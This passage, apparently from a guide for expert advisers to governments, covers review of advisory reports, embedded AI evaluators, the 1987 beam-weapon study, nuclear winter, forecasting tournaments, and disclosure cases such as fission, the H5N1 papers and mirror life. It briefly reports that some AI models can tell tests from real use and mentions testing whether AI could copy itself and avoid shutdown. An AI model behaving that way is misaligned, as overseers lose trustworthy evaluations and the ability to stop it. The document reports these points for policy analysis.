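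The main complaints about these reviews are that they are slow and that reviewers remove things that are not secret. Richard Immerman, a historian who took a temporary post in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, complained that reviewers had cut material he had found in published sources. He and four other former officials challenged the system, and an appeals court upheld it in 2021. Researchers have also had trouble finding out how the reviews work. The Knight Institute's *FOIA Request 1* (2018) is part of a set of three lawsuits seeking records about the reviews, including correspondence about texts that 22 former national security officials had submitted.

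Some review is reasonable, because an author cannot always tell which harmless-looking detail would help an enemy. But the reviewing agency may also be the one the author is criticising. For example, before the public release of the Franck Report in 1946, a military censor toned down its estimate of how destructive future bombs would be.

### Embedded evaluators at AI companies

FACA and FOIA do not cover an evaluator who works inside a private company, so what the public learns depends almost entirely on the contract. Anthropic announced such an arrangement in October 2026 and described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI did the same in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

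| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | The company cannot veto a report | The assessors publish independently |
| What the company may remove | Narrow passages | Confidential information |

METR seems to have the stronger terms at Anthropic. An evaluator with an employee's access can follow an unexpected clue without first asking permission, which an evaluator with an agreed scope may have to do. The right to remove "confidential information" also sounds broader than a right to narrow redactions, because a company can call almost anything unpublished confidential. But someone has to decide what counts as narrow, and an evaluator with no right of appeal would have to accept Anthropic's opinion.

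OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay is sensible if a report describes a flaw that criminals could exploit. A delay until after a new model is released would be much worse, because officials and customers would learn of a danger too late to prevent the release.

OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of involving four organisations. Readers can compare their findings, and if one becomes too friendly with the company or leaves, the others can continue. Anthropic gives its best terms to only one organisation, so the value of those terms depends on that organisation staying independent. The other evaluators it works with get less access and more limited rights to publish.

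Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is useful, but it makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers and a bank cannot remove them if it dislikes their findings. But METR can publish its findings, whereas the law keeps most of the bank examiners' findings secret. A government that relies on embedded evaluators should find out what happens if the company ends the contract, and whether the evaluators could then explain why it ended.

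### Military ethics panels in Britain and France

Britain has no equivalent of FACA. A ministry can form an advisory panel without a charter and need not open its meetings. The Ministry of Defence formed such a panel, with members from universities and industry, to advise on the ethics of military AI. It described the panel's role and named the members in June 2022, when it published its AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. In December 2023, the House of Lords committee on AI in weapons called on the ministry to publish the panel's agendas and minutes as well.

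Anyone can request the panel's papers under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000. The ministry can refuse if disclosure would harm defence or inhibit frank advice, but for most such reasons it must also weigh that harm against the public interest in releasing the paper. An independent commissioner can review its decision. American law has no such general balancing test for advice, so a request for JASON's crop report might have had a better chance under British law. But a British requester must already know that a paper exists, while in America FACA is supposed to make agencies announce advisory meetings in advance.

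By contrast, France's armed forces ministry has published several opinions from its defence ethics committee, which it set up in January 2020 with civilian and military members. In an opinion from April 2021, the committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but to keep studying weapons with some autonomous functions. Outsiders did not hear the discussion, but they can read the committee's reasons and judge whether the ministry has followed the advice. For an ethics panel, published reasons are more useful than minutes that record who spoke but omit the argument.

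### Candour and security against accountability

Officials usually defend closed meetings by saying that experts speak more frankly in private, and this is true of early discussion. Scientists who know the press won't report their bad ideas will probably suggest more ideas, including some good ones. Advisers may also find it easier to criticise a general's favourite weapon if the general can change course without public embarrassment.

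But the argument for privacy gets weaker as the work proceeds. By the time a panel has agreed on a report, its members have decided what they are willing to sign. If they would give different advice in public, the minister needs to know why. Privacy can also make members less candid, because those who have business with the ministry can flatter it without anyone outside noticing.

Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. JASON's 1967 study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam examined which American bases a small nuclear force could destroy, and publishing it would have helped the Soviet Union. But secrecy also hid the study's advice against using the weapons. Where secrecy is unavoidable, a second group of experts with security clearances can at least check the work.

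Strict openness rules can also lead officials to seek advice privately. If a chartered committee takes months to set up and any journalist can request its papers, a minister in a hurry will be tempted to call a few friends or hire a contractor. Loosening some rules, for example by letting agencies create short-lived committees quickly, might therefore produce more openness overall. It would be better to also require contractors' panels to publish their members' names, the question they were asked and an unclassified summary. This would reveal very little to an enemy but would let outsiders notice a one-sided panel.

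### Minimum terms for an adviser

An adviser has the most bargaining power before starting work, when the client still wants the adviser's name. These terms should be in writing:

- **The question and the reader.** The client states what it wants to know, who will receive the answer and whether the panel comes under FACA or a similar law.
- **A public summary.** The client agrees to release an unclassified summary by a fixed date, whatever the findings are. If even the existence of the study is secret, the client names a legislative committee that will receive the report.
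- **Limited redactions.** The client may remove only listed kinds of information, such as classified facts, trade secrets and personal data. It may not remove a conclusion because it is embarrassing or rewrite a sentence under the adviser's name.
- **Visible redactions.** The published report shows where the client has removed something and gives the reason. The AI commission supplied an index of redactions with most of the batches it released to EPIC, so this is practical.
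- **A deadline and an appeal.** The client must finish its review within a set time, such as 30 days, and someone outside the office under criticism settles disputes.
- **Dissent.** Members who disagree can attach their reasons to the report, under the same redaction rules.
- **Departure.** An adviser who resigns or loses access may say so publicly and may state whether the redactions make the published report misleading, without revealing what they removed.
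- **Records.** The client and any contractor keep drafts, messages and meeting notes for an agreed number of years.

Few clients will accept every term, and a junior expert may not be able to insist on any of them. The most important are the public summary and the right to announce a departure. A summary lets outsiders judge the advice. If the client promises a summary but doesn't publish it, an adviser with the right to announce a resignation can at least warn people not to take the panel's silence for approval.

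## Working out how large the risk is

Advisers have to estimate the risk of events that may never have happened. They have no past nuclear wars between great powers or catastrophes caused by AI to count, so they can't estimate the risk from past frequency, as insurers do for house fires. Governments also keep much of the relevant data secret.

A period without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If such use had the same probability *p* every year, the chance of 81 years without it would be (1 − *p*)⁸¹, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above 3.6%. The record alone therefore cannot rule out a risk of 3.6% a year, or 31% over a decade. By the same reasoning, three years without a disaster from a new AI system cannot rule out a risk of 63% a year.

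### Assessing a danger without a record

It helps to separate questions of fact from questions of value. Whether a laser can destroy a missile 1,000 km away is a question of fact, but whether a country should build the laser also depends on what else it could buy and how much it fears an arms race. If an adviser answers both questions at once, people who dislike the policy can easily dismiss the physics.

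For the factual part, an assessor looks for limits, such as a law of physics, the best performance anyone has achieved, or the amount of material available to burn. A rough limit is enough if it answers the client's question. It also helps to choose assumptions that favour the opposite conclusion. If the original conclusion still holds, people can stop arguing about those assumptions.

Few physical limits of this kind apply to AI, so assessors rely mostly on tests of what a model can do. These tests give only a lower bound on its abilities. A model that helps a novice design a weapon in a test can probably do so elsewhere, but one that fails might have succeeded with better instructions.

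An assessor should name the observations that would change the estimate, and by how much. Where experts disagree, the client needs to know which assumption divides them, because averaging their answers hides it. Critics, including some who hope the work is wrong, should see it before publication.

### The physicists' study of beam weapons

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. The effort became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Many people expected lasers and particle beams to be its main weapons, but physicists disagreed about whether these could work. That November the American Physical Society (APS), their main professional body in the US, authorised a study, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*.

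The group had 15 members, a consultant and an executive officer. Its co-chairs were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work with lasers, and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Five members worked for military or weapons institutions: the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the military academy at West Point. Reagan's science adviser offered to look for federal money, but the group took none. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations gave $200,000 each and the society paid the rest, Physics Today reported.

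The members received secret briefings from the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office in charge of the programme, and from laboratories and contractors. In return, the government checked their report for secrets. The members submitted more than 800 pages on 25 September 1986. In December SDIO told them it considered about half of the report classified. They went through the report with officials paragraph by paragraph, and often replaced a secret figure with their own calculation or a published one. So much was missing from the version they got back in March 1987 that they refused to accept it, and Patel negotiated the return of some passages. SDIO finally cleared the report on 10 April, more than six months after receiving it.

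Six senior physicists, led by George Pake of Xerox, reviewed the work for the society. Pake wrote that the security review had caused "small but significant deletions", mainly of details about how an attacker could defeat the defence. He also assured readers that no secret information would invalidate the basic conclusions. Readers had to take this on trust, but the assurance was valuable because a group without clearances could not have given it.

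*Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, a report by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis published on 23 April, found that most of the crucial parts of a beam weapon needed to improve by several factors of ten. Even in the best circumstances, it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" before anyone could make an informed decision about whether the weapons would be effective and survive an attack. The group did not conclude that the weapons were impossible. Patel told reporters that it had not said whether the system would work because "we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means".

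The group left out costs, arms control and the software for managing a battle, which was the issue over which the computer scientist David Parnas had resigned from an SDI panel in 1985. It also largely left out rockets that destroy missiles by hitting them. This omission became more important during the study, because SDIO moved its short-term plans towards such rockets. An official could therefore accept all the study's findings and still support an early missile defence.

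### One calculation with two answers

The study's estimate for the excimer laser, which fires short pulses of ultraviolet light, shows how the group set a limit. The laser would stand on the ground, and mirrors in orbit would direct its beam onto a rising missile. The energy that each pulse needs is

*E* = *F* × π*r*² × *k*

Here *F* is the energy needed to wreck each square centimetre of the missile's skin, *r* is the radius of the spot of light in centimetres, and *k* allows for losses in the air and at the mirrors. The group's report gave *F* as 5,000 joules and *k* as 4.

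Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, put a radius of 10 cm into the formula. The result is 5,000 × π × 10², or 1.57 million joules (1.57 megajoules), at the missile and about 6 megajoules at the laser. But the report's summary gave the requirement as at least 100 megajoules. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), Canavan argued that the report contradicted its own formulas.

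The co-chairs replied that 10 cm was the smallest spot that would make a laboratory test valid. After travelling a long way through the atmosphere and between mirrors, the beam would make a spot 30 cm to 1 metre across, so at least 25 megajoules would have to reach the missile. That figure implies a radius of about 40 cm, since 5,000 × π × 40² is about 25 million. Multiplying by 4 gives the 100 megajoules in the summary.

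| | Canavan | Co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of spot | 10 cm | About 40 cm |
| Energy at the missile | 1.6 megajoules | 25 megajoules |
| Energy at the laser | 6 megajoules | 100 megajoules |
| Increase needed over the best laser pulse in 1987 (0.01 megajoules) | About 630-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Missiles each laser must hit per second | 1 | 10 |
| Average power of each laser | 6 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |

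Canavan and an ally, Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called the difference in power an error by a factor of 160, but neither side had made an arithmetic mistake. They had used different spot sizes, which accounts for a factor of about 16, and different numbers of lasers, which accounts for the remaining factor of 10. Canavan expected ten lasers to share the work, while the co-chairs assumed one.

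The co-chairs had the better argument about the size of the spot, because Canavan had not shown how the beam would stay so narrow on its way through the mirrors. The number of lasers was more a matter of design. Both points affected how far existing lasers fell short, but even by Canavan's figures the pulse had to be about 630 times as strong as the best anyone had produced.

The group could have avoided some of this trouble by printing the full calculation beside its conclusion. According to Physics Today (1987), Patel had defended the report differently in June 1987, saying that Canavan had applied a formula meant for X-rays to the excimer laser. Patel co-chaired the group and still gave two explanations of the same number in five months, so other readers had little chance of reconstructing it.

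### What the critics got right

The report contained one plain error. Its first conclusion said that the best chemical laser, which draws its energy from burning gases, had a power of just over 200 kilowatts, a hundredth of what a weapon needed. The true figure was above 1,000 kilowatts, so the laser fell short by a factor of about 20. The group had used the correct number, but SDIO changed it during the security review. Officials relented after a trade magazine printed the real figure, and the group then corrected the chapter but forgot to correct the summary. Outsiders who accept secret briefings should expect such accidents and recheck every altered number before printing.

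Most of the harsher criticism is in the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987). Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society who then chaired SDI's scientific advisory committee, told Republican members of Congress that the report was "not worthy of serious consideration". He, Wood and Canavan complained that every error made missile defence look harder than it was. These critics were looking for errors that hurt their programme and had little reason to report any others, so the errors they found could be one-sided even if the report's errors were random.

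Wood and Canavan also objected, rightly, that SDIO had read the report for secrets but that nobody had asked it for technical comments. If asked, SDIO could have caught the mistake about the chemical laser, and the group could have printed SDIO's objections beside its own replies, as Congress's auditors routinely do when they review an agency.

The report's most famous number, its timescale of ten years, was also its weakest. Holmes (1987), in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, wrote for the conservative Heritage Foundation that the group had failed to substantiate it. SDIO made the same complaint. So, in effect, did Petras Avizonis, a member of the group, who told an Albuquerque newspaper that ten years was a great overgeneralisation and that the members had not tried to work out the time for each component in any detail. The report did argue that in large systems the basic science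 is usually fixed more than a decade before deployment. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the group should have labelled its estimate as judgement, since readers naturally assumed that it rested on calculations like the one for the laser.

The estimate has held up fairly well. In 1987 the best iodine laser produced 5 kilowatts, and the group thought a weapon would need at least 100,000 times as much. By 2010 the Pentagon had a Boeing 747 carrying an iodine laser of roughly a megawatt, about 200 times as powerful as the 1987 laser. It destroyed a short-range missile in a test, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme soon afterwards. No country is known to have a beam weapon that can stop an intercontinental missile. This is an imperfect test of the forecast, though, because the United States also cut the research after the Cold War.

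### Keeping the findings apart from the policy

The day after the release, the society's governing council adopted a statement that the United States should not commit early to deploying SDI. It put the statement on the same page as a summary of the study's findings. Seitz promptly cited the statement as evidence that the whole study was political.

Fourteen of the people who had worked on the study protested in an open letter, *The APS Council and the DEW study* (Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues, 1987). They objected to being included in statements on "matters neither we nor they studied". Val Fitch, the society's president, replied that the press had almost ignored the statement, but conceded that it might have been better not to repeat the findings in it.

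In the same exchange of letters, Richard Wilson of Harvard, who had led the society's study of radioactive releases from reactor accidents, described a stricter approach. When he presented the study, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked him four times whether to change the rules for emergency planning. Each time, Wilson answered that his group had not studied the question and offered to give his personal opinion the next day. He then avoided sharing his other views on nuclear power publicly for six months. He thought this restraint was the reason that people on all sides read the report.

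### Missile defence since 1987

The society has returned to missile defence several times, including in a 2003 study of shooting down missiles while their engines are still burning. Its latest study, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), revised a report from 2022. Lamb and her colleagues chose questions "narrow enough to be answered with some confidence", namely whether American defences could stop one nuclear missile from North Korea, or ten launched in quick succession, now or within 15 years.

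They also assumed that each missile carried a single warhead that could not manoeuvre, which made the defence's task easier than it might really be. Even so, they judged that American capabilities were low and would probably stay low for the whole 15 years. They estimated that stopping ten solid-fuelled missiles would take about 16,000 orbiting interceptors, because nearly all of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at launch. Russia and China have more and better missiles, so the result also counts against larger schemes that the study did not cover.

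Tests of American missile defenses have not been realistic. The existing system in Alaska and California has yet to show that it can reliably stop a realistic threat, according to the summary of a 2026 talk, the American Physical Society's *The "Golden Dome"*. ACDIS (2026), a University of Illinois seminar on the Golden Dome missile shield, repeated one of the experts' most quoted findings, that no American system has demonstrated that it can intercept "even a single warhead during a nuclear attack". This is weaker evidence, because no such attack has happened and so no system could have demonstrated it.

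The 2025 group's ten members included staff of two nuclear weapons laboratories, but also two people from organisations that have long criticised missile defence. The 1987 group was harder to criticise for its membership.

### Nuclear winter

Physicists assessing a beam weapon could compare it with a real laser in a laboratory, but the scientists who raised the alarm about nuclear winter had nothing similar to measure. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published *Nuclear Winter* in *Science*. They argued that soot from burning cities would fill the upper air, block sunlight and cool the land. In their main case, a war with 5,000 megatons of explosives, temperatures inland fell to between −15 and −25 °C. They found that even 100 megatons might be enough if the bombs fell on cities.

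The 1983 nuclear winter model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air above dry land, without winds or the warmth of the oceans. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and reported in 1986 that the cooling after a nuclear war would be much milder, though still dangerous to crops. By then the argument was also political. Carl Sagan, who had worked on the first model, had presented its results in a popular magazine before *Science* printed them, and had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could set off the cooling.

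The largest uncertainty was the amount of soot. A National Research Council committee estimated in 1985 that a major war might produce 20 to 650 million tonnes of smoke. In the laser dispute, a 16-fold disagreement did not change the conclusion, because both estimates were far beyond what any laser could do. The 32-fold range for smoke, however, covers outcomes from a modest effect to a global famine. An assessor therefore needs to ask both how wide the disputed range is and whether a government would act differently at one end than at the other.

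The dispute continued even as climate models improved. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues calculated that sunlight would heat the soot and lift it higher, so the cooling would last for years. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn and stopped the simulation too early. Both groups were competent at climate modelling, but they disagreed about what happens in the first few hours of a city fire.

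Congress asked the National Academies to review the question, and their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, appeared in 2025. The committee traced the effects of nuclear explosions through fires, smoke and climate to harvests and societies. It found serious gaps in the data at each stage and did not settle on one figure for the cooling. It sensibly recommended, more than 40 years late, that several groups run their models on the same scenarios to show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the assumptions about fire.

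### Forecasting tournaments

When physics gives no limit, an assessor can ask many people for probabilities and later check who was right. The largest attempt to do this for global catastrophes was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and specialists in dangers such as AI and nuclear war. The 169 participants made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. The institute paid them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

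The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The groups were closer on nuclear war. Specialists gave an 8% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4%. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

Each group was probably biased. People who think a technology may end the world are more likely to make a career of studying it, so the specialists were not a neutral sample. Superforecasters have learned that dramatic change is usually slower than people expect, which helps them on most questions but misleads them when a technology is moving fast.

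By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. Language models did much better on three standard tests than either group expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%.

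These results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' predictions of how soon AI will advance. They are a weaker reason to accept the specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction, because AI could become powerful without becoming uncontrollable. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their belief in long-term danger.

In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from the two extremes of the argument to look for evidence that would settle it. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being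 shut down. But the participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Governments should therefore plan for the experts to keep disagreeing.

The institute now also runs a standing panel of several hundred specialists. In results published in November 2025, they gave about a 23% chance to the fastest of three scenarios for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Repeated surveys suit a fast-changing subject better than one large tournament because a client can see how opinion is shifting. But the surveys still measure only what specialists believe, and specialists have so far tended to underestimate AI progress.

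### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, led more than 30 writers. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Mila, Bengio's research institute, served as its secretariat.

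Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and companies and civil society groups. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which sell the systems being assessed. The writers had full control of the text and decided which comments to use, so no government or company could veto a finding. The published list of countries that nominated panel members includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.

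The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, which keeps assessment separate from policy advice, as the physicists of 1987 wanted. But the choice of which risks to assess also reflects values. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged the narrower scope and pointed to other bodies that study the omitted harms, including the United Nations panel.

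The International AI Safety Report 2026 mostly presents disagreement by describing the competing possibilities. For example, it says that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow (because of shortages of data or energy, for instance), continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically (if AI speeds up AI research, for instance). On employment, it reports that some economists expect new jobs to replace lost ones, while others expect lasting falls in jobs and wages. This is honest and readable, but an official cannot tell how many experts hold each opinion, and a disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. Publishing the reviewers' comments with the writers' replies, as the UN's climate panel does, could help.

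Bengio and colleagues also describe how some models can now distinguish tests from real use, a problem the physicists did not have, so a dangerous ability may not show up before release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies were right to be cautious, although they could not infer much from these results about how likely the danger was.

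SDIO complained in 1987 that the physicists' report was out of date when it was published. That complaint applies even more to reports on AI. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An adviser who cites an annual report on AI should give the date of each measurement and check for newer measurements.

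### Putting the estimate into words or numbers

Officials can misunderstand even a good estimate. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had supervised the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Ten years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President John F. Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance". The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant about 30%.

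Experiments support using numbers. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from UN climate reports on people in 24 countries. Readers interpreted phrases such as "very likely" as much closer to even odds than the authors intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

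In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser found that national security professionals who received estimates as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received them in words, and more willing to wait for further information. Officials often worry that numbers will have the opposite effect, making a guess look scientific and encouraging recklessness. But when the professionals made the estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the poorer forecasters. This suggests that advisers should give officials numbers but check their own estimates against past results. The participants were judging hypothetical cases, and a minister under pressure may behave differently.

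Words for probability are least suitable for small chances of enormous harm. The lowest phrase on the standard scale of American intelligence agencies, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%. An official who followed this scale would use that phrase for the AI specialists' 3% estimate of the chance of human extinction, which most people would consider intolerable. The scale has no phrase for the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

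A useful estimate for a minister would give the range, who supports each end of it, the main reason they differ and what evidence would change it. For the excimer laser in 1987, an adviser might have written: "The laser needs pulses between 600 and 10,000 times as strong as today's. The range depends mainly on how tightly the beam can be focused after passing through the atmosphere, and a high-power test would narrow it."

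## Telling a government about a dangerous discovery

Some findings are dangerous because anyone who learns of them can do more harm. An expert outside government who has such a finding must decide whom to tell first, how much detail to give, whether to tell one government or several, when to publish, and who should make the final decisions.

The standard practice for researchers who find a fault in software is to tell the program's maker privately and publish after a deadline, often 90 days. This usually works because the maker can repair the fault and wants to. Someone who discovers a new way to make a bomb has no equivalent of the maker to tell, and the officials with the most power to act may also be the ones who most want the bomb.

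### Fission, 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew which element might sustain one. He patented the idea in Britain and offered the patent to the government so that it would stay secret. The War Office saw no reason to keep it secret, but the Admiralty accepted it in 1936.

In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split other atoms, a chain reaction would be possible. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the question. Szilard warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments, and said that physicists in America were discussing whether to hold back their findings.

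Joliot's group published evidence of the extra neutrons in *Nature* on 18 March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams at Columbia University in New York, had found the same thing and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Szilard's allies cabled Paris and London to propose that everyone delay publication. British physicists were willing, but Joliot refused in early April, pointing out that the American press had already reported related work. He also believed in open science and wanted credit for his group. The Columbia papers then appeared, and on 22 April the Paris group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released.

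Within days of the Paris papers, the German physicists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to their war ministry that the first country to use the new explosive would have an unsurpassable advantage. The papers also prompted George Thomson in London to ask the British government for uranium.

Joliot's refusal probably brought these approaches forward by weeks or months. Laboratories in Paris and New York had made the measurement at almost the same time, and German physicists were able to make it too. Szilard's plan could work only if every competent group agreed, including some in Germany whom nobody could ask.

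He had more success in 1940, when Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement of a cheap reactor material. A German physicist got the same measurement wrong, and the German programme turned to a much scarcer one, though historians disagree about how much this error mattered. That year American journals also began sending papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American names had vanished from the journals, and wrote to Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb.

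### When a warning becomes a suggestion

The letter that Einstein signed in August 1939 began as a plan to warn Belgium, which controlled rich uranium deposits in the Congo. Szilard feared that Germany might try to buy the ore, and he went to Einstein because Einstein knew the Belgian royal family. The plan changed when Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to Roosevelt, offered to take a letter to the White House.

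The final version of Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt warned of a bomb and reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. It asked him to keep in permanent contact with the physicists, secure a supply of ore and help to speed up the experiments. It proposed no limits on what the United States might do with the results. Scientists at the Chicago laboratory raised the question of limits with the government in June 1945, when the bomb was nearly ready.

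Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October 1939. By his account, Roosevelt understood the point to be that the Nazis should not "blow us up". The president set up a committee, which obtained $6,000 for materials. The large American effort began only after a British report arrived in 1941, so the letter did not launch the Manhattan Project by itself.

That report also grew out of a warning. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government on how a bomb might work. They thought it would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. But they also thought that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, and that the best reply to one was the threat of a British bomb. They therefore advised starting work even if Britain never meant to attack with it. A government committee studied the idea, and in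 the summer of 1941 it recommended building the bomb because it was likely to be decisive in the war.

Everyone in this sequence understood the physicists correctly. If the only defence against a weapon is to own one, a warning about it is also a proposal to build it, and a ministry of war will treat it as one. A warning can also give a hostile reader the idea of acquiring the weapon. In a 1999 memo that a reporter later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

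An adviser can reduce, but not remove, this danger by putting the protective step first, proving that the threat is real without explaining how to produce it, and involving an office whose only job is defence. In his 1939 letter to Roosevelt, Einstein could also have asked for a study of international control. Roosevelt would probably still have put the bomb first, but someone in the government would have had the job of thinking about the alternative.

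### The flu papers

In 2011 two teams funded by the American government produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the one in Wisconsin. Wild H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom passed from one person to another.

Fouchier sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*. The government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, to review both. The board unanimously advised that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government made the advice public on 20 December 2011. The board could not enforce it. The editors of *Science* wanted a way to get the full paper to public health scientists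 who needed it.

Nobody could devise a workable system for sharing the details privately. A government office would have had to decide which scientists in which countries should get them, and American export and public-records laws made such sharing difficult. Countries where the virus was circulating, such as Indonesia and Vietnam, had the most use for the findings and had supplied samples for flu research. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting of 22 experts, many of them flu researchers with a stake in the outcome, favoured full publication after a delay.

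The board met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed itself. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further changes. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone misuse the work. They had heard new evidence, some of it secret, that the data could help health officials spot dangerous changes in wild viruses. Fouchier had also made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that officials had arranged a one-sided meeting.

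Each decision was defensible on the evidence the board had at the time. The main mistake came earlier, when the funders approved the experiments without deciding what would happen to the results. By the time the board saw the papers, Fouchier had described his work at a conference and drafts had reached many readers. The US government issued a policy on 29 March 2012 requiring agencies to look for such risks before and during a project.

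The Dutch authorities also had a say. They insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his final paper abroad, and granted it in April. If they had refused, an American board's vote for publication would have had little effect.

### Mirror life

The molecules of living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would be built from the opposite forms. Thirty-eight scientists argued in *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should make one, because the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and it could spread unchecked by the predators that limit ordinary bacteria. They thought making one was at least a decade away.

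They published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article, which let other biologists test the argument. The public warning drew attention to the idea, but the idea was already in the scientific literature and some laboratories were working towards it. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been doing such work herself and stopped. Private advice to one government would have done little to restrain researchers elsewhere, and the organism would have endangered the country that made it as much as any other.

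Official bodies responded in 2025 with advice. Britain's Government Office for Science published an assessment, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Donors paid for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that helped organise conferences in Paris and Manchester that year. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" had asked research funders to make clear that they would not support work on mirror organisms. Withholding money may be the most practical control, since making such an organism would take years of funding. By the end of 2025 no country was known to have passed a law specifically against making them.

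Scientists still disagree about where research should stop. Mirror molecules that cannot reproduce may make useful medicines, and some chemists fear that a ban would cover their work. This is much easier to debate a decade before anyone could make a mirror organism than it was with the flu papers, when researchers had already made the viruses.

### The cryptography disclosure

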